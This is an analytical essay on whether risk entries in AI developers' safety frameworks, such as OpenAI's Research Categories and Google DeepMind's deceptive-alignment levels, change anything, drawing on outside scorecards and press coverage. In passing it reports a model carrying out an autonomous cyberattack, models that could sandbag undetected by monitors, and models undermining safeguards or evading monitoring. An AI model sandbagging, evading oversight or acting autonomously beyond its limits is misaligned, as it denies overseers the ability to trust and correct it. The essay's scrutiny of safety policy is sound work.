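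Naming a risk can hurt a developer's reputation later, mainly if the developer does nothing about it. OpenAI gave a cyberattack without human direction as its example of long-range autonomy 15 months before its models carried one out, so it can't claim that nobody had foreseen one. After an accident, a company that named the risk and ignored it looks worse than one that never thought of it. Listing a risk is therefore slight evidence that a company is acting on it, but only if the company thinks an accident is reasonably likely and expects people to remember what it wrote.

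Detailed commitments may also expose a company to liability, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges. Research entries carry little of this risk because they contain few details.

Even a strict promise does little to constrain a developer who faces no penalty for breaking it. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI promised that independent outsiders would audit its risk scores. According to Zach Stein-Perlman, OpenAI ignored that commitment, and the 2025 version weakened it.

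### How observers received the entries

When Google DeepMind published its deceptive alignment section in February 2025, its announcement twice described the approach as "industry leading". The approach consisted only of two thresholds, a proposed monitor and a research programme. The claim may well have been true, but few developers had any policy on the subject, so a company could lead without doing much.

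Some press coverage was more generous than the text. The headline of The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's new AI safety guidelines* described the guidelines as aiming "to stop systems from outsmarting humans", but the article made clear that Google DeepMind was still looking for a way to handle models that could get around monitoring.

But The Decoder's article also reported that the safety measures it described were already part of Gemini 2.0's development. Google DeepMind had written only that it used its framework when evaluating models such as Gemini 2.0, and the deceptive alignment section was new. A reader could easily have concluded that Google was already monitoring its models for deceptive reasoning.

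In Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025), the reporter gave his own view that deceptive models sound scary but are "nothing to lose sleep over". He was reassured that so many people are watching AI safety, "including the companies making it", and he thought any law passed then would soon be out of date. If readers draw the same conclusion, a company that gets credit for listing a risk could gain more than good publicity, because support for regulation could weaken. The reporter may well have held these views before he read the framework.

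Specialists were harder to impress. Stein-Perlman thought OpenAI's decision to add the Research Categories seemed good, and he gave the company some credit for naming the risks. But in the same paragraph, he worried that models would undermine safeguards in ways that were hard to notice, and that OpenAI had no real plan for this and didn't take it seriously.

Journalists have also been less generous when reporting on outside assessments. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) covered ratings by SaferAI, a French non-profit that scores safety frameworks. A year later, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented the Future of Life Institute's index as evidence that the voluntary system had begun to erode. Neither headline contains praise for covering more risks. These few articles suggest that an entry gets most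 of its good publicity at launch, when the company's own announcement is the main source.

### How the scorecards count a named risk

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes seven criteria and 21 indicators, partly to promote a "race to the top" in which developers compete on safety. If a scorecard gives points for naming a risk, developers will also compete to name risks.

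The Future of Life Institute published its latest index in July 2026, with evidence up to 3 June. Seven experts graded the companies in six domains, though not every expert graded every domain. The safety frameworks domain has four indicators: how a company identifies risks, analyses them, treats them, and assigns responsibility for them. Naming a risk without setting a threshold could help a company on identification but should hurt it on analysis, where graders look for measurable thresholds that trigger a response.

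The Institute set no weights and let each expert decide what mattered most, so nobody outside the panel can tell how much each part counted. Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-. The Institute's summary of the reasons doesn't mention OpenAI's Research Categories. It focuses on issues such as the OpenAI leadership's power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group and the clause that lets the company adjust its safeguards when competitors have weaker ones.

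The Future of Life Institute's progress highlights for Google DeepMind include the addition of manipulation, misalignment and internal deployment to the company's framework. This credit was fair, since all three came with some duties by version 3.1. The Institute also criticised Google DeepMind for weakening its commitment to pause, and concluded that the published frameworks in general have "weak teeth".

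Four companies with no framework of their own got a little credit for having signed general safety commitments. DeepSeek and Mistral still failed. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which also had dedicated safety teams, got a D-.

SaferAI's method makes it possible to work out how much naming a risk adds to a framework's score. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. One criterion is whether the framework covers the main risks in the research literature. A framework gets credit for breaking "loss of control" into parts such as autonomous replication or deception, even if it attaches no duty to them. Another criterion is whether the company justifies leaving out the risks it omits. A separate group of criteria covers "assurance processes", which produce positive evidence that a model is safe and are the main protection against a model that causes harm by itself.

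| SaferAI criterion | Share of total score | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers the main risks | 5% | 75% | 75% |
| Justifies exclusions | 5% | 50% | 10% |
| Assurance processes | 3.75% | 30% | 22% |
| Whole framework | 100% | 33% | 20% |

No company scored higher than 75% for covering the main risks, and the median was 25%. If OpenAI had named no loss-of-control risks and dropped to the median, its overall score of 33% would have fallen by 2.5 points. It would still have come second, behind Anthropic on 34% and well ahead of the next company on 24%. Naming risks therefore earns a company few points, but so does protecting people from them. If OpenAI had tripled its assurance score to 90%, it would have gained only 2.25 points on the assurance criteria, though it would probably have gained more elsewhere, for example for better thresholds.

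Other parts of the method penalize empty entries. The researchers scored wording such as "we may consider" lower than "we will". This is one reason Google DeepMind scored slightly below Meta, although it covers more risks.

Stelling and colleagues also described OpenAI's framework more favourably than its text supports. They justified its high score for coverage partly by saying that OpenAI had broken autonomy risks into "tracked subcategories", and listed long-range autonomy, sandbagging, autonomous replication and undermining safeguards. All four are Research Categories, so OpenAI doesn't track any of them. This is probably a slip, but the researchers had read the framework closely enough to score it on 65 criteria, and most readers will have spent much less time on it.

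They praised Google DeepMind for being the only company to divide misalignment risk into tiers. Their scores apply to version 3.0, since they include harmful manipulation and came out before version 3.1. In version 3.0, the misalignment levels were "for illustration only".

Comparing OpenAI with Cohere, a smaller developer, shows how much presentation can matter. Cohere excluded autonomy and self-replication from its framework because studies of these risks were immature and often lacked clear threat models. OpenAI gave much the same reason for leaving them out of its Tracked Categories. Neither company had a threshold for replication, but Cohere scored 10% for coverage and 10% for justifying its exclusions, while OpenAI scored 75% and 50%. Part of the gap is fair, because OpenAI promised research and Cohere also left out other risks. The rest exists because OpenAI listed the risks under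 a heading, while Cohere admitted that its framework didn't cover them.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They score whether a commitment is present rather than how good it is, and they warn that public ratings may encourage companies to make commitments mainly for their reputation. They also argue that companies often respond to public evaluation, but their evidence is thin. They cite work on recruitment and on shaming corporate offenders, along with a study of contraceptive use among Nigerian adolescents, which must be a citation error. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so the companies' current scores may be different.

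### Whether anything follows from an entry

Evidence on whether entries change decisions is the hardest to get, because companies make most of those decisions in private. OpenAI's internal reviews of its five Research Categories could have led to changes that outsiders don't know about. They can see only that OpenAI had not promoted any of the five by early December 2026.

In the clearest public case of a Research Category affecting a decision, the result was fewer safeguards. OpenAI cited the lack of evidence of long-range autonomy when it decided that GPT-5.3-Codex didn't need misalignment safeguards. An entry like this isn't cosmetic, since it changed a decision, but it is arguably worse than a cosmetic one.

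Google DeepMind's first misalignment level is the best evidence against the view that these categories are cosmetic, because it gained tests and, later, duties. But the company dropped the second level, so the same section of the framework supports both sides.

Companies can also fail to keep promises much firmer than a research entry. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, after promising in its framework to share evaluation results. xAI's draft framework set specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded on cyber tests. xAI removed the thresholds from the final version, which it published a month after releasing the model. If this is common, whether a company acts depends more on its willingness to be bound than on the risk's tier.

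### What an entry is still good for

Defenders of lower tiers can reply that a published entry gives people something to hold the developer to. A researcher who wants computing time for a sandbagging test can cite the company's framework. An auditor with inside access could ask for the dates of OpenAI's periodic reviews and what the Safety Advisory Group did with each one, and a journalist could ask why a category is missing from a system card. These requests would be harder to make if the company had written nothing.

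This reply works better for people inside the company than for outsiders. OpenAI could tell a journalist that the research continues, and the journalist would have no way to check. The people best placed to use an entry also depend on the company for their jobs or access.

A second defence is that an entry is easier to promote later. When Google DeepMind turned its first misalignment level into a Tracked Capability Level, it already had the wording and a set of tests. A developer starting from nothing would have had to produce both, probably after an incident had made them urgent.

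Naming a risk in a framework can also reduce the pressure to do more about it, because managers can tell staff and critics that the framework already covers it. The evidence doesn't settle whether naming a risk usually increases or reduces that pressure. It probably depends on whether anyone has to revisit the entry by a certain date.

If a company had never named a risk, adding an entry with a definition and a promise of research is usually better than leaving the risk out. For a demoted risk such as autonomous replication, it is better to compare the new entry with the old rule.

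A gap in protection is easier to notice when a framework omits a risk than when it lists the risk in a non-binding category. Anyone who reads Cohere's framework can see that it offers no protection against a model that copies itself. A reader of OpenAI's framework has to work out what a Research Category is and compare it with a Tracked Category to reach the same conclusion. A company could avoid this problem by stating in each non-binding entry that no safeguard depends on it.

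### Signs an outsider can check

Since outsiders can't see most decisions, they have to look for things that a cosmetic entry would be unlikely to have.

| Sign | What counts | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Review date | A date by which the company will publish a decision to promote, keep or drop the entry | A promise to review the research "periodically" |
| Criteria for promotion | A described ability or test result that would move the risk into a stricter tier | An undefined amount of "sufficient" evidence |
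| Published results | Results for each major model under the name of the risk, including embarrassing ones | Summaries that appear when the company finds them feasible |
| A changed decision | A delay, restriction or safeguard that the company attributes to the entry | A safeguard that it added because of an accident |

A review date is the easiest sign for a company to provide, so it is also the least informative. METR (2025) lists the intention to update a policy periodically among the common elements of companies' safety policies, so a general promise to do this doesn't distinguish one company from another. A date attached to a single entry is more useful because the public can see if the company misses it.

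OpenAI partly meets the standard on promotion criteria. Outsiders can see from its five criteria for a Tracked Category what kind of evidence would count, but OpenAI doesn't describe what a mature threat model for autonomy or replication would look like. SaferAI sensibly gives extra credit to a company that lists the risks it might monitor in future and states precisely what would make it start.

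Published results are stronger evidence of serious testing when they make the developer look bad to customers and regulators. OpenAI reported that its monitors would probably not catch GPT-6 Astra if the model sandbagged. A developer that wanted only the credit for covering sandbagging would have had little reason to run that test. Missing tests matter too, and a reader can ask why Astra's capability assessment has no replication test.

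A changed decision is the best sign that a risk category has an effect, but it is also the hardest sign to attribute to the category. The safeguards OpenAI added between August and November 2026 cover much of what its entries on long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards describe. But OpenAI cited Astra's hacking ability and the attack on Hugging Face as the reasons for the August measures, and it would presumably have taken them even if it had never written the Research Categories. A sentence in a system card could be better evidence, for example one reporting that the company held a model back for three weeks because the model did badly on a sandbagging test.
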